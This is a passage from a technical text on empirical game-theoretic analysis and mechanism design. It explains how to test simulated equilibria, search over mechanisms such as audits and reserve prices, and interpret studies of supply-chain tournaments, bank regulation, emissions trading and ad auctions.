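Separate searches often find different strategies, so the strategies from one search can be used to test the equilibrium from another. The analyst measures what a single participant would earn by switching from that equilibrium to each strategy found elsewhere. In a symmetric game, this requires estimating one average payoff per strategy. Forty strategies with 200 runs each, at one second per run, would take a little over two hours.

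In the two-seller example, a search that found only gaming would fail this test if another search had found fake reviews. If neither search had found them, the pooled regret would still be zero.

Smith and colleagues used a more controlled version of this test. They took a fixed set of strategies from PSRO runs that they had left out of the results, six for most games and nine for one. They measured each solution's regret against both this set and the strategies from its own run. Without the common set, a solution could look stable only because its run had found few strategies to deviate to.

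Pooling strategies from several runs is still a poor substitute for computing a best response. Wang and colleagues compared the two in Leduc poker, a simplified game for which they could compute exact best responses. They ran each of three meta-strategy solvers three times and took 150 strategies per player from each run, which gave a pool of 1,350 per player. Profiles with high regret in the full game often had quite low regret within the pool. The uniform solver's profiles had lower regret than the others within the pool, but higher regret in the full game. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against an even mixture of opponents had made these strategies harder for the rest of the pool to exploit.

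A gain in the pooled test shows that the search missed a profitable strategy. The next step is to merge the strategies into one table, simulate the missing profiles and solve for an equilibrium again. If every search's equilibrium fails the test, all the searches probably stopped too early.

When nothing in the pool is profitable, the searches may all have missed the same profitable strategies, especially if they used the same solver. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) found that regularised replicator dynamics outperformed existing solvers in various games. At least one of the pooled searches should therefore use a different solver.

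### Ask experts to attack the equilibrium

People who know the market, such as experienced sellers or fraud investigators on a platform, may think of schemes that a learner would almost never find. The analyst can give them the rules, the simulator and the equilibrium strategies, and pay them for every profitable deviation they find. Language models can also suggest deviations, as long as the simulator measures the results.

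The trading-agent tournaments did something similar on a larger scale. Wellman and colleagues note that the competing groups usually developed their strategies independently and took different approaches. But in several simulated trading games, automated search found strategies that outperformed earlier hand-written ones, so an expert's failure to beat the equilibrium is weak evidence that nobody could. It often helps to have the expert outline a scheme and let a learning algorithm choose the numbers, such as how long to wait before using a new account.

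If an expert's strategy earns more than the equilibrium, the analyst should add it to the table and find out why the search missed it. If the learner lacked the actions the strategy requires, it needs a wider choice of actions. If the reward comes only after a long sequence of steps, the learner may need to start from a partial version of the strategy.

Sometimes the simulator cannot represent the expert's scheme. For instance, the expert might suggest that a seller could bribe a courier to delay a rival's parcels, but the simulation has no couriers. The search cannot find such a scheme, so the modeller has to either extend the simulator or state that the forecast excludes such behaviour.

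### Plant a known exploit

The tests so far look for strategies that may not exist. To measure how well the search finds strategies that do exist, the analyst can add a loophole to a copy of the simulator, calculate what it is worth, and have a colleague who doesn't know about it run the usual search. Timbers and colleagues applied the same principle in their tests on small games, where they knew the right answer in advance.

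The loopholes should vary in difficulty. Suppose a learner has ten options at each step and starts by choosing at random. It will complete a particular three-step sequence about once in 1,000 episodes and a particular five-step sequence about once in 100,000. In 10,000 episodes of random play, it would complete the shorter one about ten times but have only about a 10 per cent chance of completing the longer one at all. A search that finds the three-step loophole may therefore have little chance of finding the five-step one.

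The search fails if it reports low regret while the planted strategy would earn clearly more against the reported equilibrium. The analyst should first play the planted strategy by hand to confirm that it earns more. If it does, the search needs more exploration, a larger budget or better initial strategies. The next trial should use a different loophole, since the repairs may have tuned the search to the original one. Once the search passes, the analyst must rerun it on the real version of the simulator, because the earlier result came from the search before it was repaired.

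Planting loopholes can show which kinds the search tends to find. For example, a test might show that the search reliably finds three-step schemes worth at least 1 to a seller and usually misses five-step schemes. A search that finds nine out of ten planted loopholes may still find fewer than 90 per cent of real ones, because analysts can only plant loopholes they have thought of, and those may be easier to find.

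### Score all searches with the same solver

Comparing several searches to see which found the best set of strategies can mislead if each search's own solver picks the mixture to score, as the earlier example with strategies A, B and C showed. Wang and colleagues found this practice in earlier research, including a paper from their own group, and in the code of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games.

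In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than the Nash solver when each search was scored using its own solver's mixture. When Wang and colleagues scored both searches with the Nash solver, there was little difference. When they scored both with projected replicator dynamics, the searches were level at first and the one using projected replicator dynamics later did better, though by less than the original comparison suggested.

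The error can also make a search look worse than it is. In Kuhn poker, the search had found the key strategies for an accurate solution by round 100, but the uniform solver's own mixture, which still included every poor early strategy, had substantial regret.

The remedy is to score every search with the same solver, ideally the minimum-regret solver. If that solver takes too much computation, Wang and colleagues recommend trying the available solvers and using whichever produces the lowest regret. If one solver does better early on and another later, the analyst can switch between phases, as long as every search is scored with the same solver in each phase.

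The Nash solver is commonly used for scoring but can be misleading. Wang and colleagues drew five small tables from Kuhn poker, each with five strategies per player. The equilibria of these tables had an average regret of 0.58 in the full game, summed over both players. The best mixtures the researchers could find in the same tables averaged 0.32.

The score of a strategy set also differs from the regret of a forecast. If the forecast uses the Nash mixture, the analyst needs to report that mixture's regret, even when another mixture of strategies in the same table has lower regret.

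### Report all the equilibria

A profile that passes every test may be only one of several possible outcomes. The three-bidder auction has an equilibrium with everyone bidding 0.3 and an approximate equilibrium with everyone bidding 0.5. The seller receives about 66 in the first case and 110 in the second. If the alternative is a fixed price that brings in 90, the auction earns the seller more only in the second case.

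According to Bighashdel and colleagues, research on PSRO has focused on finding a single equilibrium. They suggest computing all the equilibria of the current table and training a response to each. Each round then takes more computation, so the analyst can run fewer rounds. A simpler approach is to repeat the whole search with different initial strategies and solve each table from many starting mixtures.

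The analyst should report the range of outcomes, here 66 to 110, instead of an average. The average of 88 would make the fixed price look slightly better and match neither outcome. The analyst should also record, for each equilibrium, the solver and starting point that led to it, its regret and the tests it has passed. A new strategy may eliminate one equilibrium and leave the others intact, so the tests one equilibrium has passed are no evidence about the others.

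The share of runs that reach an equilibrium depends on the solver and on the starting points the analyst chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of that equilibrium's probability. Runs that start from participants' current behaviour are more informative about where a real market might go, provided that the simulated learning process resembles how participants learn.

### Separate simulator errors from flaws in the mechanism

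Learners maximise whatever payoff the program calculates, even if the calculation is wrong. In the UC-PSRO study described earlier, a flawed reward led the learners to avoid their task. More training would not have exposed the problem, because avoiding the task was profitable under that reward.

Designers sometimes restrict behaviour to keep learners away from parts of the simulation that make no sense. In the hide-and-seek study, agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside an 18-metre square. This is reasonable in a game with an arbitrary boundary, but in a market simulation, a similar penalty for "unrealistic" prices could prevent the learner from finding the manipulation the analyst is looking for.

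Suppose a simulated seller earns an extra 3 a day by repeatedly placing and cancelling orders at its own shop. The analyst can first compare the total the platform is supposed to pay out with the total the sellers receive. If the first is 20 and the second is 23, the simulation program has created the extra 3. The analyst can also replace the new scoring rule with the old flat payment. If the trick is just as profitable, the new rule is not the cause.

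Another check is to change details of the simulator that have no counterpart in the market, such as the length of a time step, the rounding or the order in which the program processes sellers. A gain that disappears when the time step changes from an hour to half an hour probably comes from the program. A stronger check is to rebuild the relevant part of the simulator independently.

Finally, the analyst checks whether the real platform would pay the seller, either by following the sequence through the platform's written rules or by trying it on a test account. If the platform would pay, the sequence exposes a flaw in the mechanism, even if the cause is a bug in the platform's payment software, because real sellers could exploit that bug too.

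If the exploit relies on a simulator error, the analyst has to correct the error, recalculate every payoff it could have affected and retrain the strategies that were trained with it. The exploit is worth keeping as a test, because it should earn nothing extra after the correction or any later change to the program.

### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the report say which strategies, algorithms, seeds and training budgets lie behind its regret figure?
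- Did new learners at least match the equilibrium payoff before the analyst concluded that they could not beat it?
- Does the equilibrium survive the strategies found in all the other runs?
- Who tried to exploit it by hand, and did they have access to the simulator?
- Which planted loopholes did the search find, and which did it miss?
- Did the same solver score every search?
- How many equilibria did the analyst find, and do they all favour the same decision?
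- Would the most profitable strategies still pay under the real rules and with a different time step?

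## Comparing mechanisms after participants have adapted

The equilibrium of one empirical game predicts what happens under one set of rules. A designer usually has several sets to choose from and wants the one that works best once participants have adapted to it. *Empirical mechanism design* finds it by solving an empirical game for each candidate. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, describe the problem as a game in two stages. The designer moves first by choosing a mechanism θ, and the participants see θ before they choose their strategies. If s(θ) is their equilibrium under θ, the designer looks for the θ with the highest value of

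W(s(θ), θ)

where W is whatever the designer cares about, averaged over the participants' private information. A fixed-behaviour simulation maximises W(s₀, θ) instead, with the same behaviour s₀ under every mechanism.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the intended outcome and the measured target separately.
2. List the candidate mechanisms, including the current one, and any constraints they must meet.
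3. Simulate each candidate with participants' present behaviour, and record both quantities.
4. Search for strategies and equilibria under each candidate.
5. Record both quantities again at every equilibrium.
6. Choose by the intended outcome, and look for candidates where the two quantities have moved apart.

For the platform with two sellers, the intended outcome is real value to customers and the measured target is the total score. The live platform records only the score, but a simulator can report both if it calculates real value from the sellers' actions and not from their scores.

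The score and value both start at 20, but after sellers adapt, the score rises to 28 and value falls to 8. A gap that opens only after adaptation is a warning sign because it means the rule rewards sellers for raising the score without raising value. If the two had differed from the start, the score would be a poor measure, and the platform could correct it by studying its current sellers. If the two have different units, the analyst can compare percentage changes.

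Constraints typically require that participants gain from taking part, or that the designer raises a minimum revenue. A program cannot check these for every possible combination of private values, so Vorobeychik and colleagues check a random sample. If 58 draws show no violation, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the constraint fails in at most 5 per cent of cases. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 298 draws. Both figures assume that every failure rate was equally likely before sampling.

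### How strong an audit has to be

Suppose the platform keeps the score but adds an audit that removes some of the points sellers gain by gaming. Gaming now produces a score of g instead of 14, and still costs 1. A seller with the same score as its rival receives 10 of the 20. To cover its cost, gaming against a rival who serves must bring in more than 11, which is a share of more than 55 per cent:

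g / (g + 10) > 0.55, so g > 5.5 / 0.45 = 12.22

The threshold is the same when the rival games. A seller who also games receives 10 and keeps 9, while one who goes back to serving receives 20 × 10/(10 + g), which is more than 9 when g is below 12.22. Serving is therefore the best response below the threshold, whatever the rival does, and real value is 20. Above the threshold, both sellers game and real value is 8. To make serving the best response, the audit needs to remove only 1.8 of the 4 points that gaming adds.

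An audit that catches only some gaming sellers works in much the same way. If it resets a caught seller's score to 10, gaming against an honest rival earns 9 when caught and 10.67 otherwise, so gaming stops being profitable once the audit catches more than 40 per cent of attempts. Wrongly lowering honest sellers' scores weakens the deterrent, because sellers respond to the ratio between the two scores. If the audit mistakenly lowers the honest score from 10 to 9, the gaming score has to fall below 11 to deter gaming.

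A simulation would have trouble locating this threshold exactly. At a gaming score of 12.3, a seller gains only 0.03 by gaming. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 3 from run to run, distinguishing that gain from zero takes more than 70,000 runs of each profile. The platform would do better to leave a margin, such as a score of 11, at which a seller loses about 0.5 by gaming.

### Why each candidate needs its own search

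The audit calculation left out fake reviews, which score 20 and cost 2. By the same reasoning, they stop being worthwhile once their score falls below 15. Suppose the platform can audit gaming, check that reviews come from real purchases, or do both. Auditing cuts the score from gaming to 12, and checking purchases cuts the score from fake reviews to 14. The table gives the total score followed by the real value.

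| Mechanism | Before adaptation | Equilibrium with old strategies (serve, game) | Equilibrium after a fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 20, 20 | 28, 8 | 40, 0 |
| Gaming audit | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| Review check | 20, 20 | 28, 8 | 28, 8 |
| Both | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

An analyst who reuses the old strategies finds that the gaming audit works perfectly on its own and that the review check achieves nothing. If the platform dropped the review check because of this finding, it would save the cost of the check, but its customers would get no real value.

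Reusing strategies adapted to the current rule favours candidates that block the old exploits, even if they leave other exploits open or create new ones. It most disadvantages candidates close to the current rule, because the old strategies already suit that rule. A radically new mechanism may look safe only because nobody has tried to exploit it. It may also give participants new options, such as appealing against an audit, that the old strategies don't include.

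A fair comparison needs a separate strategy search for each candidate mechanism, with equal computing budgets. Otherwise the candidate that gets the most thorough search will tend to look the worst. The analyst can then test every strategy found under one candidate against the equilibria of the others, which takes little computation. Areyan Viqueira warns that empirical mechanism design is only as effective as the set of strategies it uses, and so devotes a large part of the thesis to designing good bidding rules for advertising auctions.

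### Ways to search over mechanisms

A designer with four candidates can solve all four games. Many mechanisms, however, have a setting that can take any value, such as a tax rate or the strength of an audit. Return to the sellers who can only serve or game, and suppose that each point the audit removes costs the platform the equivalent of 1 unit of customer value:

| Gaming score after audit | Real value | Cost of audit | Net value |
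|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 13 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 11 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

A *grid search* solves the game at each listed value and picks 12. It is simple, shows the whole curve, and works well with one or two settings. With three settings and ten values each, the designer would need to solve 1,000 games.

Hill climbing solves fewer games by moving to a neighbouring setting whenever that improves the result. Starting from no audit, it would stop immediately, because a weak audit lowers net value from 8 to 7. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a worse setting, commonly with probability e^(−loss/temperature), and lowers the temperature as it goes. At a temperature of 2 it accepts a loss of 1 about 61 per cent of the time, so it has a good chance of getting past the weak audit to the much better setting beyond it. At 0.25 it accepts the same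 loss only 2 per cent of the time.

Vorobeychik and colleagues tested simulated annealing on a design problem whose answer they could derive. Two people want different options, and the value each places on getting their way is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets their choice and pays the other h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid. The designer wants the average gains of winner and loser to be as equal as possible. When the winner pays half the winning bid (h = ½, k = 0), each person bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium, and the winner gains 2/9 more than the loser on average. From every random start, the search ended with the winner paying the full losing bid (h = 0, k = 1). This halves the difference to 1/9, the lowest possible under any rule of this form.

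A simulation with fixed behaviour would not have shown the improvement, which comes entirely from the way bids adjust. If players kept bidding two thirds of their value, the average compensation would be 2/9 under either rule and the winner's lead would not change. The test was easy, with two players and a simple objective, and the equilibrium solver handles only a restricted class of two-player games.

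*Bayesian optimisation* is useful when the simulator is so slow that the designer can solve only a few dozen games. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every untried setting. It then solves the game at a setting where the prediction is high or the uncertainty is large. The usual models assume that similar settings give similar results, so a sudden jump like the one at 12.2 can make their predictions inaccurate.

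Areyan Viqueira proves that, for a finite list of settings, an algorithm finds an approximately best one with high probability. The reasoning is similar to that behind the earlier payoff bounds. If every candidate's estimated result is within ε of its true result, the candidate with the highest estimate is within 2ε of the best. For continuous settings, the thesis uses Bayesian optimisation and supports it with experiments instead of a proof.

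### One payoff model for a whole family of mechanisms

All these methods need less simulation if the analyst can reuse data across settings. A *game family* is a set of games that differ only in some parameter, such as an auction's reserve price. *Game-Family Learning for Simulation-Based Games* (Gatchel, 2025) describes training one neural network on the whole family. The network also takes the parameter as input, so data from one setting improves predictions for nearby settings. In tests on random games with varying numbers of players, the single model predicted payoffs more accurately than separate models trained on the same total data, and it remained more accurate with less data.

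*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) applied this to search advertising. Five advertisers compete for four slots. Each knows its value per click, drawn from 0 to 25, and its quality score, drawn from 0 to 1. The auction ranks advertisers by bid times quality, and an advertiser can win a slot only if this product reaches a reserve r. The publisher chooses r to maximise revenue.

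Bidding has two stages. Advertisers first submit a bid and see which slot they would get and the prices of all the slots. They may then submit a revised bid, but it reaches the auction in time only with some probability, so the first bid may be the one that counts. Each of the ten strategies combines one of five opening bids (the advertiser's value rounded down, minus 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8) with one of two second-stage rules, either keeping the bid or switching to the best response to the provisional result.

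They compared two kinds of payoff model. The *ex ante* model takes the rivals' mixture of strategies and the reserve, and predicts what each strategy earns on average over all the values and quality scores an advertiser might have. The *interim* model also takes the advertiser's own value and quality score, together called its *type*, and predicts what each strategy earns for that type. Averaging these predictions over thousands of random types gives an estimate comparable to the ex ante model's. They trained six networks of each kind, dividing a budget of one million simulator queries differently for each network. All the training reserves were between 0.01 and 8.

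The test covered 300 reserves from 0.05 to 15. For reserves up to 8, the two models predicted payoffs about equally well, as long as the interim model averaged over at least 5,000 types. Above 8, the ex ante model's errors rose sharply, while the interim model's stayed low. This is probably because a high reserve excludes most advertisers, but the few who qualify can earn a lot. Even an advertiser that bids its full value has only about a 30 per cent chance of meeting a reserve of 8, and about a 9 per cent chance of meeting a reserve of 15. The interim model can learn that an advertiser's prospects depend on whether its value times quality reaches the reserve. The ex ante model works only with an average, which hides this dependence.

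Replicator dynamics then searched each model for equilibria with a regret of at most 0.01, and fresh simulations tested every candidate. These are the averages over the six networks of each kind:

| Result | Ex ante | Interim |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that failed the test, reserves up to 8 | 1.58% | 1.52% |
| Candidates that failed the test, reserves above 8 | 43.71% | 1.85% |
| Runs that stalled because all predicted payoffs were zero, reserves above 8 | 8.69% | 0% |
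| Reserves above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium, out of 140 | 69.17 | 2.17 |

Above 8, the ex ante model's regret estimates were off by around 0.01, which was as much regret as the analysts were willing to accept. A designer who trusted its predictions without further simulation would often have based a revenue forecast on a false equilibrium.

This mattered for the choice of reserve because revenue was highest on a plateau from roughly 6 to 8, at the edge of the training data. Gatchel and Wellman could not rule out a second peak near 11 with the ex ante model because its results had so many gaps at higher reserves. With the interim model, they could be confident that the best reserve was below 9. But when they trained the models only on reserves up to 4 or 5, both extrapolated about equally well, and with a maximum of 1 to 3, both soon failed. Those runs also had less data and reused settings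 tuned for the full range, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from the narrower range itself.

Several reserve prices had more than one equilibrium, and neighbouring reserve prices sometimes produced different ones. Taking the first equilibrium the solver returned made the revenue curve erratic, so revenue was averaged over all the confirmed equilibria. Hill climbing and simulated annealing were also tested against the revenue curve from the grid. The best of five random starts came on average within 2.25 per cent of the grid's highest revenue, with only 30 to 50 per cent as many games solved.

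The interim model can also generate new strategies. It divides advertisers into five equal-sized groups by value times quality, then combines the most profitable of the ten original strategies for each group. At the reserves with the highest revenue, a bidder who switched to a combined strategy gained more than 0.01, so the equilibria behind the revenue forecast were no longer within their tolerance once that strategy was available. Gatchel and Wellman note that the model would have to be extended to include the new strategy in order to find new equilibria and a new best reserve.

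Gatchel describes doing this in a loop. Each round finds the best reserve, adds a combined strategy that beats the equilibrium at that reserve, retrains the model without new simulations, and chooses the reserve again. The results suggested that even a couple of rounds led to choices that improved revenue, but the summary doesn't give a figure. The loop can only recombine the original ten bidding rules, so finding a new kind of bid would require a wider search like those described earlier, which Gatchel proposes as future work.

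### Letting the designer learn too

A mechanism may have too many possible settings for any of these methods. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a government that sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets in steps of 5 per cent, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The government can also change the rates every simulated year. Solving a game for each schedule is infeasible, so the paper uses *two-level reinforcement learning*. The simulated workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with effort. At the same time, another neural network, the planner, learns to set taxes that maximise social welfare.

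Letting both sides learn at once is unstable because each side's learning changes the other's problem. In the two-seller example, suppose the platform's planner weakens the audit so that gaming scores 13. Sellers would now do better by gaming, but those who have been serving need time to discover this. Until then, the planner sees a real value of 20 at a lower cost and learns that weak audits are good. When the sellers start gaming, value collapses and the planner tightens the audit. The sellers slowly return to serving, and the cycle can begin again. During each delay, the planner is in effect learning from a fixed-behaviour simulation. Random exploration by both sides adds further noise.

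Zheng and colleagues therefore trained in stages, so that the workers could respond sensibly to many tax schedules before the planner started to optimise. In the first phase, the workers practised without taxes for 25 or 50 million steps (the paper gives both figures). The penalty for effort started low and rose gradually. Most actions take effort and few produce income, so beginners who faced the full penalty could learn to do nothing.

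The second phase introduced taxes and lasted another billion steps. The highest rate the planner could set started at 10 per cent and rose over 27 million steps, because workers would have learned that work was pointless if the planner had tried a rate near 100 per cent early on.

The planner also had to choose almost at random at first. *Entropy* measures how random a choice is:

entropy = −[p₁·ln(p₁) + p₂·ln(p₂) + …]

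where each p is the probability of one option. A planner that always picks the same rate for a bracket has an entropy of 0, and one that picks evenly among all 21 rates has an entropy of about 3.04. *Entropy regularisation* adds a multiple of this figure to the learner's objective, so that it gives up some reward in order to keep trying different options. Zheng and colleagues set the multiple high for the planner at first and reduced it over 50 million steps. The workers met a wide range of taxes early on and learned to adjust their behaviour to the rates they saw. A milder version for both sides throughout training kept them from settling too soon on a poor choice.

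The equivalent for the two sellers would be to start with audits of random strength, until they learned to serve when gaming scores less than 12.2 and to game when it scores more. If the planner started optimising then, it would see the true effect of a weak audit almost immediately.

Staged training makes learning more likely to settle down, but it doesn't show that the result is an equilibrium. Two-level learning also produces no payoff table from which to calculate regret. The analyst should therefore freeze the planner's final policy and test the participants' strategies with new learners, as after any other search. Repeating the process with different random seeds would show whether it always leads to similar rules. It is sensible to use two-level learning to find a few candidate mechanisms, then use the full procedure to compare them with the current rule.

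*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) avoids tuning a mechanism against participants who are still adapting. It replaces them with a neural network already trained to predict the equilibrium of any payoff table up to a certain size. A second network proposes changes to the payoffs and adjusts its proposals according to how the first predicts players would respond. Once trained, the second network can design incentives for a whole class of games without a new search for each one. The experiments used games with two to sixteen actions per player.

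Their method needs an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the incentives, but Nash equilibria can appear or vanish abruptly, so they use *correlated equilibria*. In these, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. They allow a small tolerance for regret and select the most random equilibrium within it. For the audit example, suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the equilibrium is a looser version in which players decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. Each seller would then game half the time at a gaming score of 12, 19 per cent of the time at 11 and 10 per cent at 10. The jump at 12.2 becomes a slope that the network can follow. But the slope comes from the tolerance, and real sellers might all stop gaming at 12 or settle on a different equilibrium. The method also requires a payoff table, so an analyst with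 only a simulator would have to estimate one first.

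## What studies found when participants could adapt

When a designer replaces mechanism θ₀ with θ₁ and participants move from behaviour s₀ to s₁, the effect on an outcome W has two parts:

W(s₁, θ₁) − W(s₀, θ₀) = [W(s₀, θ₁) − W(s₀, θ₀)] + [W(s₁, θ₁) − W(s₀, θ₁)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the only part that a fixed-behaviour simulation measures, and the second is the effect of adaptation. For the two sellers and the new score, real value changed by 0 directly and by −12 through adaptation. If the direct effect is not zero, adaptation reverses the conclusion only when its effect has the opposite sign and is larger in size. Such reversals have been less common in applied studies than one might expect from the two-seller example.

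### Storage charges in the supply-chain tournament

In 2003, the first year of the supply-chain tournament, suppliers began each game with all their capacity free and their prices at the minimum. Most of the programs acting as PC manufacturers learned to place huge orders on the first day, before they had any information about customer demand. When demand was low, all of them could lose money. For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing, divided the customer market into segments and introduced a charge for storing components. Early orders stayed high in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the charge fivefold. First-day orders still ended up 14 per cent above the 2003 level, excluding games in which a program blocked its rivals' orders.

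In *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman investigated whether a higher storage charge would have worked. They used the tournament's own server as their simulator. Every manufacturer ran the same program, Deep Maize, and chose only how much to order on the first day: 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5 times the program's usual amount. They tried annual storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 per cent. In six months they ran 2,670 games, which covered about a tenth of the possible profiles.

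Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, measured early buying by adding up the six manufacturers' multipliers. A total of 3.0 commits about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. They looked for a charge that would bring the total below 2.0, or about 22 per cent of capacity, which was still more than they wanted. At the charge used in the final round, their methods predicted totals between 3.0 and 4.5, and the total in the real tournament was somewhat higher. A straight line through the upper estimates suggested a charge of 320 per cent would reach the target. When they simulated that charge, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, hardly lower than at 200 per cent, and the manufacturers almost always made a loss. They concluded that no reasonable charge was likely to have had the desired effect.

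A likely reason is that the charge applied to stored components, while the problem was early ordering. A manufacturer could order on the first day and have the components delivered months later. In the 2004 final, the program UMTac-04 placed almost all its orders in the first two days, but its components arrived on day 94 on average. It paid for storage only from delivery, so even a high charge left much of the advantage of ordering early.

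A fixed-behaviour simulation would not have helped here because first-day orders would have been an input. Any storage charge would have reduced profits but left those orders unchanged. The organisers' intuition was better, since higher charges did reduce early buying, but they overestimated by how much.

The estimates are rough, because the predicted range includes every profile in which no manufacturer was known to gain more than $2.5 million by switching. That is a large margin compared with the average of $10.28 million a game that the winner of the 2004 final earned. The strategies were also very limited, and no first-day multiplier could represent the scheme FreeAgent used to win that final. FreeAgent ordered processors on the first day like everyone else, but used its requests for other components to tie up the suppliers and block its rivals. One rival, SouthamptonSCM, finished its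 games with an average of more than 57,000 unsold components, partly because it could not get the matching parts. The study is still good evidence that storage charges were too weak a remedy, but it could not have predicted how the best program would play.

### Bank regulation

The Basel rules are international standards that require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. Critics have called them too simple and even counterproductive. Researchers have used agent-based models to examine such concerns. For example, *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, by Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, compares three credit policies in a simulated market of value investors. One of the policies leaves the market unregulated except for a cap on borrowing.

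A simplified example shows how such a rule could backfire. A bank has 10 of capital and 100 of assets, and the rule limits its assets to ten times its capital. If asset prices fall by 2 per cent, the bank has 98 of assets but only 8 of capital, so its limit is now 80 and it must sell 18. If every bank does the same, the sales push prices down further and force more sales.

This assumes that banks always borrow up to the limit. A bank that expects forced sales to be expensive might start with 80 of assets instead. After the same fall in prices, it would have 78.4 of assets and 8.4 of capital, a ratio of 9.3, and wouldn't have to sell anything. If banks find it worthwhile to keep such a margin, a simulation in which they always borrow the maximum would exaggerate the danger.

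Cheng (2020), in *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*, let banks adapt in two models of the financial system, one built around an asset market and the other around a debt market, and used empirical game-theoretic analysis to find the equilibria under the regulations in both. The Basel rules were largely beneficial for financial stability, contrary to critics' arguments. Cheng's summary gives the direction of this result but not its size. It also compares the result with the critics' general view, but a reversal can be attributed to adaptation only if banks with fixed behaviour do badly under the rules in the same simulator. Otherwise, the difference might come from the model of the market.

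### Trading emissions credits

Cheng also studied the American market in which carmakers trade emissions credits. Under Environmental Protection Agency rules, each vehicle sold earns or uses up credits, and a carmaker's balance for the year must not be negative. Electric cars mostly earn credits, while the more profitable trucks and SUVs use them. Trading means that firms don't each have to balance their own sales, because one that is good at making clean cars can sell credits to one that is good at making trucks.

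Earlier research on cars had mostly equated the cost of compliance with the cost of making vehicles more efficient, without modelling how firms compete. In *Cap-and-Trade Emissions Regulation*, Cheng, Engel and Wellman (2019) simulated three carmakers selling 14 types of vehicle, with costs and consumer demand supplied by an industry sponsor. Ford, where Engel worked, partly funded the research. The firms could always adjust their vehicle prices until none could gain by changing its own. The researchers varied the regulation and how firms behaved in the credit market.

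In one version, the firms were price takers, who accepted a single market price for credits and traded as many as they wanted. In another, they bid strategically, each choosing one of 12 rules that combined four levels of patience over price with three levels of restraint over quantity. The price-taking version fixed the firms' behavior only in the credit market.

With price-taking firms, credit trading was more efficient than a cap without trading. Profits matched or exceeded their level in an unregulated market, but consumer surplus, the difference between what vehicles are worth to buyers and what they pay, fell sharply. The firm that sold credits dropped its most polluting trucks, and the largest buyer of those credits dropped its cleaner cars. Each firm then faced less competition in the vehicles it kept and could charge more for them.

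Strategic bidding weakened this effect without removing it. The table shows the changes relative to price-taking in a version with four trading periods:

| Firm | Total profit | Credits bought or sold | Average credit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (large, sells credits) | −4.16% | −4.26% | −1.41% |
| 2 (large, buys credits) | −9.74% | −5.09% | −1.54% |
| 3 (small, buys credits) | +4.85% | −0.69% | −0.87% |

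The large firms traded less to avoid moving the price against themselves. Firm 1 sold fewer credits, so it had more left for its own polluting vehicles and competed with Firm 2 again. The resulting price war in trucks passed some of the profits on to consumers. Total welfare fell slightly because fewer credits reached the firms that could use them best. Trading was still better than a rigid cap, and consumers still bore most of the cost.

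The true effect of strategic bidding may be larger, because in equilibrium both large firms chose the most patient and most restrained bidding rule available. As with the auction bidders who all offered the lowest permitted fraction, the table cannot show whether the firms would have gone further.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend a more fragmented industry, because consumers did best under regulation when 14 separate firms made one vehicle each. This would change the industry more than their other recommendations, but they tested it only with price-taking firms. They could not check whether it holds when firms trade credits strategically, because 14 different firms and 12 bidding rules give about 1.3 quadrillion profiles, far too many to simulate in full.

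### How much weight to give an advertisement's quality

Vorobeychik's study of search advertising compares fixed and adapted behaviour directly. The search engine ranks advertisers by

bid × (quality score)^q

where q, between 0 and 1, sets how much quality matters. Each advertiser pays just enough per click to keep its place:

price = next advertiser's bid × (next advertiser's quality / own quality)^q

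In the simulation, a low q brought in the most revenue. A high q might seem better if bids were fixed, because it puts the advertisements that attract the most clicks in the best positions. The pricing formula explains the result. Suppose two advertisers both bid 1 and have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.4. At q = 1, the advertiser with the higher score comes first and pays 1 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 per click. At q = 0, the two are tied, and if the tie goes to the same advertiser, it pays 1 per click. The order is unchanged, but revenue from the top position doubles. The advantage of a low q shrank when advertisers valued clicks differently, because q then also affected the order.

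When advertisers could adapt by choosing what fraction of their value to bid, a q near zero was still best with up to 20 advertisers. With 100, the best q rose to about 0.3. Giving quality full weight raised more revenue than ignoring it only when the advertisers with the highest values tended to have by far the worst advertisements.

The fixed bids were nevertheless far from equilibrium. In these simulations the advertisers bid their full value, but in the adapted game any advertiser doing so could more than double its payoff by bidding less. Equilibrium bids also fell further below value as q rose, which gave the search engine another reason to choose a low q, besides the direct effect on prices. High regret means that participants will change their behaviour, but the ranking of the mechanisms can stay the same if the change affects them all similarly or favours the one already ahead.

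Vorobeychik included the fixed-bid comparison because many advertisers use simple strategies and may not react to a change in the ranking rule, especially if they would gain little by reacting or don't know exactly what the rule is. If the same setting is best in both analyses, the search engine can choose it without knowing how quickly its advertisers adapt.

### Selling radio licences

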